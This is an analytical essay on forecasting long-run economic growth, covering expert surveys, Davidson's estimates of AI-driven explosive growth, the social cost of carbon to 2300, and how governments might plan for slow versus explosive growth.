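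Forecasters improve by finding out how wrong they were. An economist who predicts next year's growth can do this within months, but nobody alive today will learn whether a forecast for 2300 was right. Someone who predicts growth over three centuries therefore never builds a track record, so readers can't tell good forecasters from bad ones, and professionals have little to gain from trying. Even Karger and colleagues, whose survey stops at 2050, offered prizes for the best written explanations rather than the most accurate numbers.

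Few clients ask economists for forecasts beyond a few decades. A growth rate for 2250 would not change any decision made by a central bank or a budget office. Central banks set interest rates with the next few years in mind. Budget offices need forecasts of ten to thirty years, which are long enough to show how an aging population will affect pensions and public debt.

These are strong reasons not to name a single growth rate for the distant future, but weaker reasons not to give a range, because a very uncertain forecaster can give a very wide one.

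### A forecast for the next hundred years

Müller, Stock and Watson used data on income per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to produce probabilistic forecasts for the next hundred years.

Müller and colleagues' model splits each country's income into the average for rich countries and the country's gap from that average. Growth in the rich-country average drifts slowly around a constant rate. Each country's gap moves back toward a long-run norm, but typically takes about 230 years to get halfway there. Linking the countries this way keeps the forecasts sensible. When they extended each country's record separately, South Korea ended up more than six times as rich as the United States.

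The table gives their results for the next century. The model puts a one-in-three chance on growth outside the intervals shown.

| | Median growth per year | 67% interval | Income per head after 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 countries | 2.0% | 1.1–3.0% | 2.9–18 |
| OECD countries | 1.7% | 0.8–2.6% | 2.2–13 |
| Other countries | 2.1% | 1.1–3.0% | 3.0–20 |

For the United States alone, the interval is 0.7% to 2.6%, so Americans in the 2110s could be anywhere from two to thirteen times as rich as they are today.

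Average growth is slightly easier to predict over 100 years than over 50, because long booms and slumps partly cancel out. The typical interval narrows from 2.7 percentage points to 2.2. But the remaining error compounds for twice as long, so the level of income becomes harder to predict.

The width of these intervals depends heavily on how far Müller and colleagues assumed the growth trend could drift over a century. To isolate long-run growth, they filtered out swings that last less than about 15 years. That left roughly 16 separate pieces of information about growth in the rich countries, too few to show how large the drift could be. They therefore had to start from a range that seemed reasonable to them, and the data barely changed it. They acknowledge that others might choose a different range. Halving the assumed drift narrowed the interval for the world to 1.5–2.9%, while raising it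 by half widened the interval to 0.7–3.1%.

Nobody can test a hundred-year forecast yet, but Müller and colleagues checked shorter ones. They fitted the model to data up to 1977 and forecast how each country would do, relative to the rich-country average, over the next 20, 30 and 40 years. These forecasts were too optimistic, with about half the countries ending up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range. Forecasts starting from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

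A larger limitation is the openly stated premise that growth over the past century is a useful starting point for forecasting the next. In the model, growth in the rich countries always tends back toward an average of about 1.9% a year. Growth can't depend on the size of the economy, the number of researchers or how much work machines can do, so the model has no feedback loop that could speed growth up and no demographic transition that could end it.

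The model treats growth of 30% as practically impossible. The trend in rich-country growth typically strays about 1.1 percentage points from its average, and 30% would be some 25 times that far above it. The model leaves roughly a one-in-twenty chance that the average rate is zero or lower, because the record is short and noisy. But it bases that estimate on the scatter in past growth, not on the fall in birth rates, so the estimate is of little use for judging how likely demographic stagnation is.

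### Why climate policy needs growth paths to 2300

Economists look further ahead mainly when they estimate the cost of climate damage. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies used it for more than a decade to weigh the benefits of rules on cars and power plants, and in 2021 the federal government's interim figure was $51. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that capturing most of the damage requires a horizon of roughly 300 years, according to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022). The estimate depends on economic growth throughout that period, because a richer world may emit more and has more to lose from floods and heat, but can also better afford to adapt. Growth also affects how much weight the calculation gives to distant damage.

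The government's first estimates relied on five scenarios that ended in 2100. To extend them to 2300, officials assumed that GDP growth and population growth would each fall in a straight line to zero. The US National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) objected that officials had given no reason for this assumption, and recommended combining statistical methods with expert judgment.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, then built projections of that kind. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, started from 2,000 growth paths to 2300 simulated with Müller, Stock and Watson's model. In 2019 and 2020 they also interviewed ten economists about income per head in the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Each economist gave the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of their forecast. The panel included Charles Jones, in whose model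 growth fades when population stops growing, and Pietro Peretto, in whose model growth continues.

The interviewers also asked eleven test questions with known answers, such as how fast China had grown from 1980 to 2017. In another, they told the experts that two-year growth forecasts by the US Congressional Budget Office had missed by 1.08 points on average, and asked about the error of its five-year forecasts. The combined result gave more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and contained the truth about as often as they should. The test is useful for identifying people who know how uncertain they are, but a good score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2300.

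Most of the experts expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. In slides about the project, Rennert (2021) describes their long-run median as much lower than the statistical model's. The reason they gave most often for low growth was climate change, followed by world conflict, and for high growth it was rapid technological progress. In their combined forecast, there was a 1% chance that growth would average below −0.6% a year through 2300 and a 1% chance that it would average above 4.4%.

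Rennert and colleagues used these answers to adjust the probability of each of the 2,000 existing simulated growth paths, so that the paths as a group matched the experts' probabilities. The statistical model had all the weight until 2030. The experts' share then rose steadily, reaching 100% in 2200.

### How the climate projections treat extreme growth

The climate projections include some paths with very slow growth, and Rennert and colleagues found that these contribute substantially to the social cost of carbon. But the method limits how slow or fast the projected growth can be.

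Rennert and colleagues limit growth in their simulations to between −0.88% and +5.1% a year over the longest horizons. The limits are looser over shorter periods, where they follow the most extreme cases on record, such as the 7% a year that Equatorial Guinea averaged from 1958 to 2008. They affect less than 1% of the simulated values at each end.

There is a reasonable case for caps. Growth of 5% a year through 2300 would raise average world income above $10 billion per person, and the paths that lead there come more from the model's mathematical form than from evidence. Rennert and colleagues also point out that no country in their historical data averaged more than 3% over a full century. But a forecaster who applied that test in 1800 would have ruled out the 2% growth that the leading economies later achieved. Setting a cap from past experience means assuming that no future change will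 be as large as the industrial revolution, and much of the dispute over explosive growth is about whether that is true.

The experts' average growth rates could in principle include a short burst of explosive growth. If income grew by 30% a year for 46 years and then stopped growing, it would be about as high after 280 years as if it had grown by 4.4% a year throughout. But the simulated paths come from a model in which growth drifts around 2%, so there is practically no chance that they include such a burst.

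One expert's answers allowed for events that would end civilization. Rennert and colleagues excluded that expert, saying that such events were outside the survey's scope, didn't fit the assumptions of federal policy analysis and distorted the combined results. The exclusion is defensible for setting a carbon price, because a government can't usefully compare the costs of regulations, such as those on cars, in a future where the things they regulate no longer exist. But it means the final probabilities apply only to futures in which civilization survives.

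Rennert and colleagues drew population and income paths independently, which is an odd way to treat the possibility that depopulation will slow growth. The project's own population projections have a median of 7.5 billion people in 2300 and a 90% interval from 2.8 billion to 20.5 billion. In these draws, a world of 3 billion people is just as likely to have fast growth as a world of 20 billion, although in the semi-endogenous model the number of people largely determines whether growth lasts. Some of the experts may have allowed for falling population when they chose their medians, but the individual futures don't link population to growth.

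### The 2018 survey of growth to 2100

The interviews for the climate project followed a better-known survey. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked economists about growth in different parts of the world and compared their answers with a statistical forecast. Christensen had found only one earlier survey of experts' uncertainty about long-run growth, an unpublished one from 1995 that Nordhaus had sent to seven people.

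Their median estimate was that world income per head would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, income per head would reach 6.5 times its 2010 level by 2100. With growth one standard deviation lower or higher, it would reach 2.4 or 17 times that level. This range was much wider than the one climate researchers had been using, and the result agrees closely with that of Müller and colleagues.

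The survey is much less informative about explosive growth or stagnation. Respondents saw only twentieth-century growth data, which contain neither. The survey also asked only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so respondents didn't have to estimate the probability of growth exceeding 10% or falling to zero.

An expert who gave explosive growth a 5% chance could have given exactly the same three percentiles as one who thought it absurd. A normal distribution with a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points would fill this gap, and it puts about a 3% chance on average growth of zero or less. If the world grew by 2% a year until 2070 and by 30% a year for the rest of the century, average growth from 2010 to 2100 would be 10.6%, nearly eight standard deviations above the mean. The normal distribution makes this all but impossible, but that near-zero probability comes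 from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from the experts' answers.

### The 2026 survey on AI and growth

Karger and colleagues asked directly about AI in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They surveyed 69 academic economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts they approached completed it.

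Respondents forecast US growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They gave one forecast that took everything into account and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

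The median forecast for 2030 was about 2.5% in every group. That was almost the same as recent growth, but higher than eight of the nine outside forecasts, most of which were close to 2%. The table shows the forecasts for 2050, with the two groups of AI professionals combined. These are rates for total GDP, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for income per head above.

| | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
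|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Growth of 3.5% is fast for the United States by historical standards, but slower than its growth from 1951 to 1973. No group's median was close to 30%, even though respondents were imagining a world in which machines had outperformed people at most tasks for nearly two decades.

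This is far below what growth models imply once machines can do nearly all work. In their written explanations, few economists disputed those models directly. Most wrote instead that companies take decades to reorganize around a new technology, that power stations and chip factories take years to build, or that an aging population and trade wars would slow growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, adds that several economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Economists also expected many people to stop working in the rapid scenario, which lowers GDP growth. They forecast somewhat higher growth in output per hour, at 4%.

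Respondents may also have stayed too close to the past because the survey interface displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues accept could have anchored the answers. When they pooled the full range of opinion, they counted any growth above 10% as 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. Some experts had forecast growth well above that cap, so the pooled results can't distinguish a fast but recognizable boom from explosive growth.

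### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Many people think economic forecasts differ widely mainly because forecasters disagree about how good AI will get, as the economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the spread in economists' forecasts for 2050 into four parts.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts for 2050 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given AI progress | 75% |
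| Disagreement between economists about growth, given AI progress | 19% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. Their disagreements were overwhelmingly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. The results for 2030 are similar.

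The finding is probably right in direction but overstated. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so an economist who expected slow progress and one who expected moderate progress didn't count as disagreeing about AI. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030. If two economists both imagined rapid progress by then but disagreed about what AI could do by 2050, their difference was counted as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues note that each scenario combined software with robotics, so people may have imagined different machines. They think this had little effect, because most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in software than in robots.

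Other evidence also suggests that opinions about AI are only loosely connected to growth forecasts. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

The survey's horizon is too short to show what economists expect over the longer run. The explosion in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation and the sustained fall in population under the central projections both come well after 2050, so an economist who expected either could consistently have answered 2.5% for that year. The surveys contain almost no opinions about growth after 2100, so they give readers little basis for changing their own probabilities for that period.

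### What planners assume when nobody forecasts

When economists decline to forecast, critics usually reply that planners will extend the recent trend without noticing that this is also a forecast. Anyone who sets a carbon price, designs a nuclear waste repository or endows a foundation meant to last for centuries has to assume something about how rich later generations will be.

The first US estimates of the social cost of carbon support the reply. They also show that the default can be whatever seems convenient or cautious to the person doing the calculation, rather than the recent trend. The officials needed growth rates after 2100 and had no forecast to use, so they assumed that growth would fall in a straight line to zero. If growth were 2% in 2100, the economy would be about 7 times larger by 2300 under that assumption, compared with 52 times larger if growth stayed at 2%. The officials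 had in effect predicted stagnation, and the reviewers could find no argument for it.

For many decisions, the lack of longer forecasts does no harm. A budget office that plans to 2050 doesn't need a forecast for 2250, and over a few decades the trend is a fairly good guide unless something large changes. Economists are also right to fear that a published number would look more solid than it is. The projections to 2300 are a great improvement on a straight line to zero, but someone who sees a 98% interval from −0.6% to 4.4% could easily conclude that there's only a 2% chance of anything else. The interval leaves out one expert's catastrophe scenarios, and the paths used to produce it leave out explosive growth.

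Conditional forecasts avoid some of this trouble when a decision depends on the distant future. In their survey, Karger and colleagues asked what would follow if AI developed quickly, so they didn't need to know how it would develop. A similar survey could ask about growth in 2150 if the world's population had halved and people still did most research, or if machines did it. The answers would still be guesses, and the respondents wouldn't live to find out whether they were right. But planners could see which assumptions each forecast depended on, and could discard the forecast if births or automation took a different course.

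## How probable is each scenario?

Estimates of the chance of explosive growth this century range from almost zero to near certainty, mostly because forecasters use different methods. They can extend the recent trend, extend the long-run trend, rely on a model of what causes growth, or accept that nobody understands growth well enough to rule much out.

### What each method implies

Extending the recent trend gives explosive growth almost no chance. The statistical models and expert surveys based on twentieth-century data put 30% growth many standard deviations from the average. Roodman's fit to the long trend instead makes an explosion almost certain. Both methods take an outside view, meaning that they forecast from the record of comparable cases, but they disagree because they use different records.

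Forecasting with a causal model is an inside view, meaning that it relies on the particulars of the case. If the ideas feedback loop drove growth and falling birth rates broke it, future growth depends on who does the research. Growth accelerates if machines do nearly all of it, and fades if a shrinking number of people do. The forecast then depends mostly on what one expects of AI, and is only as reliable as the model.

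Davidson calls the remaining approach the ignorance story. On this view, growth has changed greatly before for reasons that are poorly understood, so nobody should rule out another change. Anyone confident that growth won't explode this century has to believe either that very capable AI won't arrive in that time or that every model in which such AI makes growth explode is wrong. People who say they don't understand growth can't justify either belief. Davidson finds this view reasonable but puts more weight on the feedback loop.

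In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, one side similarly argues that past accelerations are a good reason to expect some chance of another. The other side replies that electricity and computers didn't raise US growth.

The ignorance story doesn't give a definite probability, however, because the estimate depends on whether we measure history in years or in doublings of world output. Suppose the industrial revolution was the only big jump since 10,000 BCE. One jump in 12,000 years implies a chance of less than 1% that another comes by 2100. But output has doubled only about 15 times over that period, and at 3% growth it will double about three more times by 2100, which implies a chance of about 20%. The ignorance story is therefore a good argument against near-zero probabilities, but it gives little help in choosing between 2% and 20%.

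### Why the long record counts for more at long horizons

The 150 years of steady growth contain 15 separate decades, so forecasters can check how well the trend predicts ten years ahead. But 150 years is too short to check a forecast 300 years ahead. The longer record contains about 40 periods of 300 years, and its early figures, though poor, are good enough to show that growth rates have changed by a factor of ten or more.

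A trend is also more likely to break over a longer period. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate this probability when nothing is known about the causes. If a pattern has held for n years, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + t + 1) that it will hold for another t years. For a trend that has lasted 150 years, this is 94% over the next decade, 60% over the next century and 33% over the next three centuries.

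The rule covers breaks in either direction. The long record suggests the next break would be upward, while current birth rates suggest it would be downward. So a longer horizon should reduce confidence in 2% growth, but it doesn't by itself favor explosive growth over stagnation.

### Correcting the long-run fits

Forecasts that extend the long trend also start from too high a growth rate. In Roodman's model, the rate is about 7% in 2020. The model attributes the slow growth of recent decades to chance and predicts that growth will return to the fitted path almost immediately.

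Davidson built a variant that starts from actual growth instead. He divides history into periods in which GWP rose by a factor of 1.6 and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To simulate the future, he picks one of those changes at random, applies it to the current growth rate, and repeats. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time GWP doubled.

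| | Median start of explosive growth | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 2043 | 2034–2065 |
| Anchored to actual growth | 2082 | 2035–2870 |

The hyperbolic formula gives almost the same medians. If growth rises by 40% with each doubling, B is about 0.49. Growth then takes about 23 years to reach 30% from 7%, but 62 years from 3%. The 40-year delay therefore comes almost entirely from the lower starting rate.

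Davidson also tried giving older data less weight, so that growth in 1820 counts about half as much as growth in 2000. The median then moves to 2093, with a 15% chance that growth never explodes. He thinks his variant probably overcorrects, because in it every slow period permanently lowers later growth, whereas growth might partly return to its earlier path. The prediction of explosive growth by 2100 still holds if he drops all the data before 1300, but not if he drops everything before 1600.

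The correction changes the starting point but doesn't account for the broken feedback loop. If growth can accelerate only once AI replaces workers, the date moves later still. If AI takes three decades to replace them, the median moves to about 2110.

### Davidson's 2021 estimate

Davidson based his probability of explosive growth mainly on the causal model. He put the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives more than 10%. He chose this minimum to show that the possibility deserves attention.

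His best guess, in an appendix, is about 30%. There he also estimates a chance of about 45% that a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top professional could do remotely, will exist by 2080, which would leave two decades for growth to speed up. He combines three sources for this estimate: a survey of AI researchers (45%), a colleague's forecast of when enough computing power will be affordable (about 50%, as he reads it), and his own study of historical analogies (15%). He gives most of the weight to the computing forecast.

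If such AI arrives, he gives an 80% chance that it would tend to make growth explode, and then a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent this. Together these imply a 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives. Multiplying by the 45% chance that it does arrive gives 27%. Other causes of explosive growth, such as running copies of human minds on computers, add about one percentage point.

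| Growth of income per head to 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% on average | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% on average | about 40% |

The figures don't add up to 100% because he rounded them. Without the virtual worker, he thinks slower growth is the most likely outcome, at about 65%, because the number of researchers would grow more slowly along with the population. The last row includes a century of 1% growth, which would make people 2.7 times as rich, so it isn't the probability of stagnation.

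Davidson warns that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15% or as high as 60%. His 25% for bottlenecks is probably the least well supported number, since he had done very little research on the question, and it is also the one his critics dispute most.

### Benjamin Jones's review and Davidson's replies

Davidson published eight reviews of his report. Benjamin Jones, an economist who had earlier written a paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, wrote one of the most skeptical. He praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth "very unlikely", though he declined to give a probability.

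He first objects to the argument that growth might rise tenfold again because it did so before, from 0.3% to 3%. That ratio depends on how slow early growth was. If it was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History reliably shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points, and a second rise of that size would take it only to about 6%.

In his reply to Jones, Davidson imagines economists in 1600 who knew that growth had once risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One who counted only percentage points would have wrongly dismissed 3% growth as absurd. To keep ratios between growth rates meaningful, Davidson suggests counting only rates that lasted for several doublings of output. The example shows that counting in percentage points has failed before, but not that ratios are a better guide. Davidson agreed to rely less on ratios.

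Jones also notes that 30% growth would multiply income about 700-fold in 25 years, although Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation. Davidson points out that much of humanity's past progress went into feeding more people rather than making them richer. He prefers to say that ten years of 30% growth would bring about as much progress as the last hundred years did.

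The main disagreement is about bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but food has become so cheap that farming now accounts for only a couple of percent of US output. Jones expects AI's products to become cheap and shrink as a share of output too. More machines also don't always give people more of what they want. Doubling the number of self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Much faster travel would need new inventions, and inventors would still have to wait for experiments and new infrastructure. Pilots and airlines would also lobby against inventions that made them obsolete.

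Davidson answers that AI could raise output a great deal before it needed new infrastructure. It could give everyone excellent medical advice, teaching and legal help, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. If lobbying blocked these uses in most places, one region that allowed them could grow until others did the same or it dominated the world economy.

Jones and Davidson then compared calculations of how much income would rise if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones finds a rise of only 50%, while Davidson finds a fourfold rise. In the weak-link formula, Jones's result corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.37 and Davidson's to 0.67, so they differ because of a fairly small difference in one uncertain number. Even a fourfold rise would take little more than five years at 30% growth. For the explosion to last longer, AI would have to keep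 moving into new tasks, such as building things with robots or extending people's lives, as Davidson expects it might.

By the end, Jones and Davidson agreed more about short bursts of explosive growth than about long ones. Jones found a decade of 30% annual growth more plausible than a century, since a century at that rate would multiply income 250 billion times. Davidson agreed that long periods are less likely. But he suggested, drawing on a review by the economist Anton Korinek, that output might grow explosively for longer if it included what AI systems and robots consume. Such growth could meet his definition of explosive without making people much richer.

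The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* treats his report as a useful thought experiment with limited methods. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who notes that even today's growth, continued for a century, would make the world economy about 30 times larger, which can't mean 30 times as much of the same things. This warning is fair, but it also applies to steady growth.

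### What recent AI progress changes

Newer forecasts mostly raise the first factor, the chance that capable AI arrives in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It finds that experts' predicted dates for AGI have moved over five years from mid-century toward the near term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a median date of 2050, and most of its experts expect AGI before 2100.

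AI could also improve quickly once it automates its own development. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that this automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year. This estimate, too, concerns the speed of AI progress, not its effect on the economy.

The size of the change depends on what counts as capable enough. In one of the surveys that the 2026 review covers, the date for full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still after 2100. A forecaster who uses this stricter definition should have a lower first factor and a higher second one, because an economy that has automated all its labor has fewer bottlenecks. Combining the early date for AGI with the strong economic effects of full automation would make the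 product too large.

Each cell in the table is the product of the two factors. The columns are Davidson's minimum, his best guess in 2021, and a much higher figure for someone persuaded by recent progress. The top row is for someone who finds Jones's objections convincing.

| Chance that such AI causes explosive growth | AI 30% likely | AI 45% likely | AI 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
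| One third | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 18% | 27% | 54% |

No matter how certain AI becomes, the product can't exceed the second factor. In 2021 a skeptic could doubt either the technology or its effects. As AI improves, the debate narrows to its effects, which is where Karger and colleagues found that economists mostly disagree.

If the first factor rises to 90% and Davidson's other numbers stay the same, the chance of slow growth falls from about 40% to 15%, because the case for slow growth assumes that people still do most of the research. Recent AI progress is therefore stronger evidence against stagnation than for explosive growth, since AI that does much of the research could keep growth going without making it explosive.

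Recent work on the second factor consists mostly of models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how progress in one field of research helps others and how higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

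In a simulation reported in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50 to 70%. The model's standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61, which is close to Davidson's figure and about twice the 0.3 that Charles Jones and Tonetti use. If half of all tasks became free, output would rise 2.9-fold under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.61, but 1.35-fold with 0.3.

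In these models, growth can explode without complete automation, which makes the second factor more plausible. But the models don't measure how easily abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work, so a skeptic has little reason to change that number. Conversable Economist argues that the right question for total growth is what else holds the economy back, rather than how fast AI progresses. Better evidence on the second factor would have to come from the economy itself, such as a rising share of income going to the tasks that AI makes cheap.

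### How unlikely scenarios can dominate the average

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a 40% chance to slow growth over the next 100 years, 50% to steady growth and 10% to explosive growth. Income per head grows by an average of 0.5% a year in the slow scenario and 2% in the steady one. In the explosive scenario, it grows by 30% a year for 20 years and by 2% a year in the other 80.

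| Scenario | Probability | Income after 100 years (today = 1) | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Steady | 50% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Explosive | 10% | 927 | 92.7 |

The median outcome is 7.2, the same as under the old trend, but the mean is 97. About 96% of that mean comes from the explosive scenario, which has only a 10% chance. If slow growth stays at 40% and the other two scenarios get 30% each, the median is still 7.2, but the mean rises to about 281.

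So two people can share a median forecast of 2% growth and still disagree completely about whether growth might explode. A median near the old trend isn't evidence that a forecaster has dismissed the other scenarios. It also doesn't justify planning as if steady growth were certain, since steady growth has only a 50% chance in this example.

The mean can mislead in the other direction. In this example, mean income rises by a factor of 97, but there is a 90% chance that income rises by a factor of 7.2 or less. The mean also depends on how long the burst of explosive growth lasts, which nobody can estimate well. It is 12 if the burst lasts ten years and about 1,050 if it lasts thirty.

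The explosive scenario accounts for most of the mean of 97, but not most of the average benefit to people, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. If each doubling of income is worth the same to a person, however rich they are, this gamble is worth about as much as a certain 6.5-fold rise, slightly less than the old trend would deliver.

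## How should plans for transformative AI allow for both scenarios?

A government can plan for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, without knowing whether growth will explode or fade. Some decisions are sensible in both scenarios. When a decision looks wise in one scenario but wasteful in the other, the choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how late the government could still change course.

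### Which decisions depend on the scenario?

| Decision | If growth fades | If growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more on AI safety | Small cost, some benefit | Very large benefit |
| Borrow more now | Debt grows relative to GDP | Debt shrinks relative to GDP |
| Cut carbon emissions | Helps people who are little richer than we are | Helps people who can better protect themselves, but emissions might be higher |
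| Pay people to have more children | Could delay stagnation | Hardly affects growth |

The value of AI safety work, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, depends least on which scenario occurs. AI could be dangerous without causing explosive growth, and if AI progress stalled completely, the wasted money would be small compared with most public budgets.

The case for public borrowing is weaker if growth stops than if it accelerates. Suppose a government owes a year's GDP at a fixed real interest rate of 3% and adds the interest to the debt. If output stops growing, the debt doubles relative to GDP in about 23 years. If output grows by 30% a year for ten years, the debt shrinks to about a tenth of GDP. But interest rates would probably rise along with growth, so a government that had to keep renewing short-term loans would lose most of this gain. Issuing thirty-year bonds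 at a fixed rate would protect the government from rising rates, though it would overpay if growth faded and rates fell. Tax revenue might also lag behind output, because machines could replace workers and reduce the wages that governments tax.

Cutting emissions is worthwhile in both scenarios, since poorer generations would find it harder to adapt and richer ones might face more damage. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. This argument is weaker if AI also makes clean energy very cheap.

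Policy on births can wait longest. A child born in 2027 won't do research until about 2050, and machines may be doing most of it by then. In Charles Jones's model of a shrinking population, a society has about 260 years to act before it can no longer escape stagnation. Governments may have other good reasons to support parents, but economic growth isn't an urgent reason to do so.

### When is an unlikely scenario worth preparing for?

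Suppose explosive growth would cost an unprepared country the equivalent of one year's GDP, through lost livelihoods, cyberattacks and political upheaval. Suppose also that a program of secure computing centers, trained inspectors and new income support would cost 2% of GDP and prevent half of that loss. If p is the probability of explosive growth, the expected cost is 100p percent of GDP without the program and 2 + 50p percent with it. The program is worthwhile if p is above 4%.

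The country could also wait to pay for the program until growth starts to rise. The case for starting now depends on how much a late start would still achieve.

| Share of the loss that a late start would prevent | Start now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 25% | 7% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 48% | 50% |

So it makes sense to delay precautions that would work almost as well later, such as raising a tax, and to start early on those that take years to build.

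Ordinary booms and recessions move annual growth by around two percentage points, so it would take about four years of data to be fairly sure that average growth had risen from 2% to 4%. On the hyperbolic path with B = 0.55, growth would then take another 39 years to reach 30%, which is plenty of time to prepare. From 10%, it would take only 12 years, or 7 if B were 1. A jump could be faster still. In one of the AI simulations by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the singularity comes within six years, which is too soon for a program that takes ten years to build.

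The estimated size of the loss is the weak point in this kind of calculation, because assuming a large enough disaster can justify almost any precaution. It is easier to check how much of the loss a program would prevent, for example through exercises and trials.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI might also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much of that risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g but carries a probability δ of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is therefore worthwhile in his model if g is greater than about 6δ.

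If g is 10% and δ is 1%, people should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same, and the ratio rises from 6 to 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, with about a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, people shouldn't use the AI at all, for either value of γ.

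Jones's richer model has a single extinction risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table applies his formula to four growth rates and gives the largest risk worth taking for each.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 1.5% | 27% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |
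| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 30% |
| Infinite | anything below 100% | 7.1% | 30% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because at 10% growth people soon get nearly all the benefit that consumption can bring. So unless γ is close to 1, the long dispute about whether growth would reach 10% or 30% hardly affects how careful to be.

Longer lives matter much more, since they and extinction are both measured in years of life. But this doesn't mean people should accept a 29% risk if they can reduce it. With γ at 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, the formula implies that waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk from 10% to about 9.5%. Jones leaves safety research out of the model but notes that it could justify delay.

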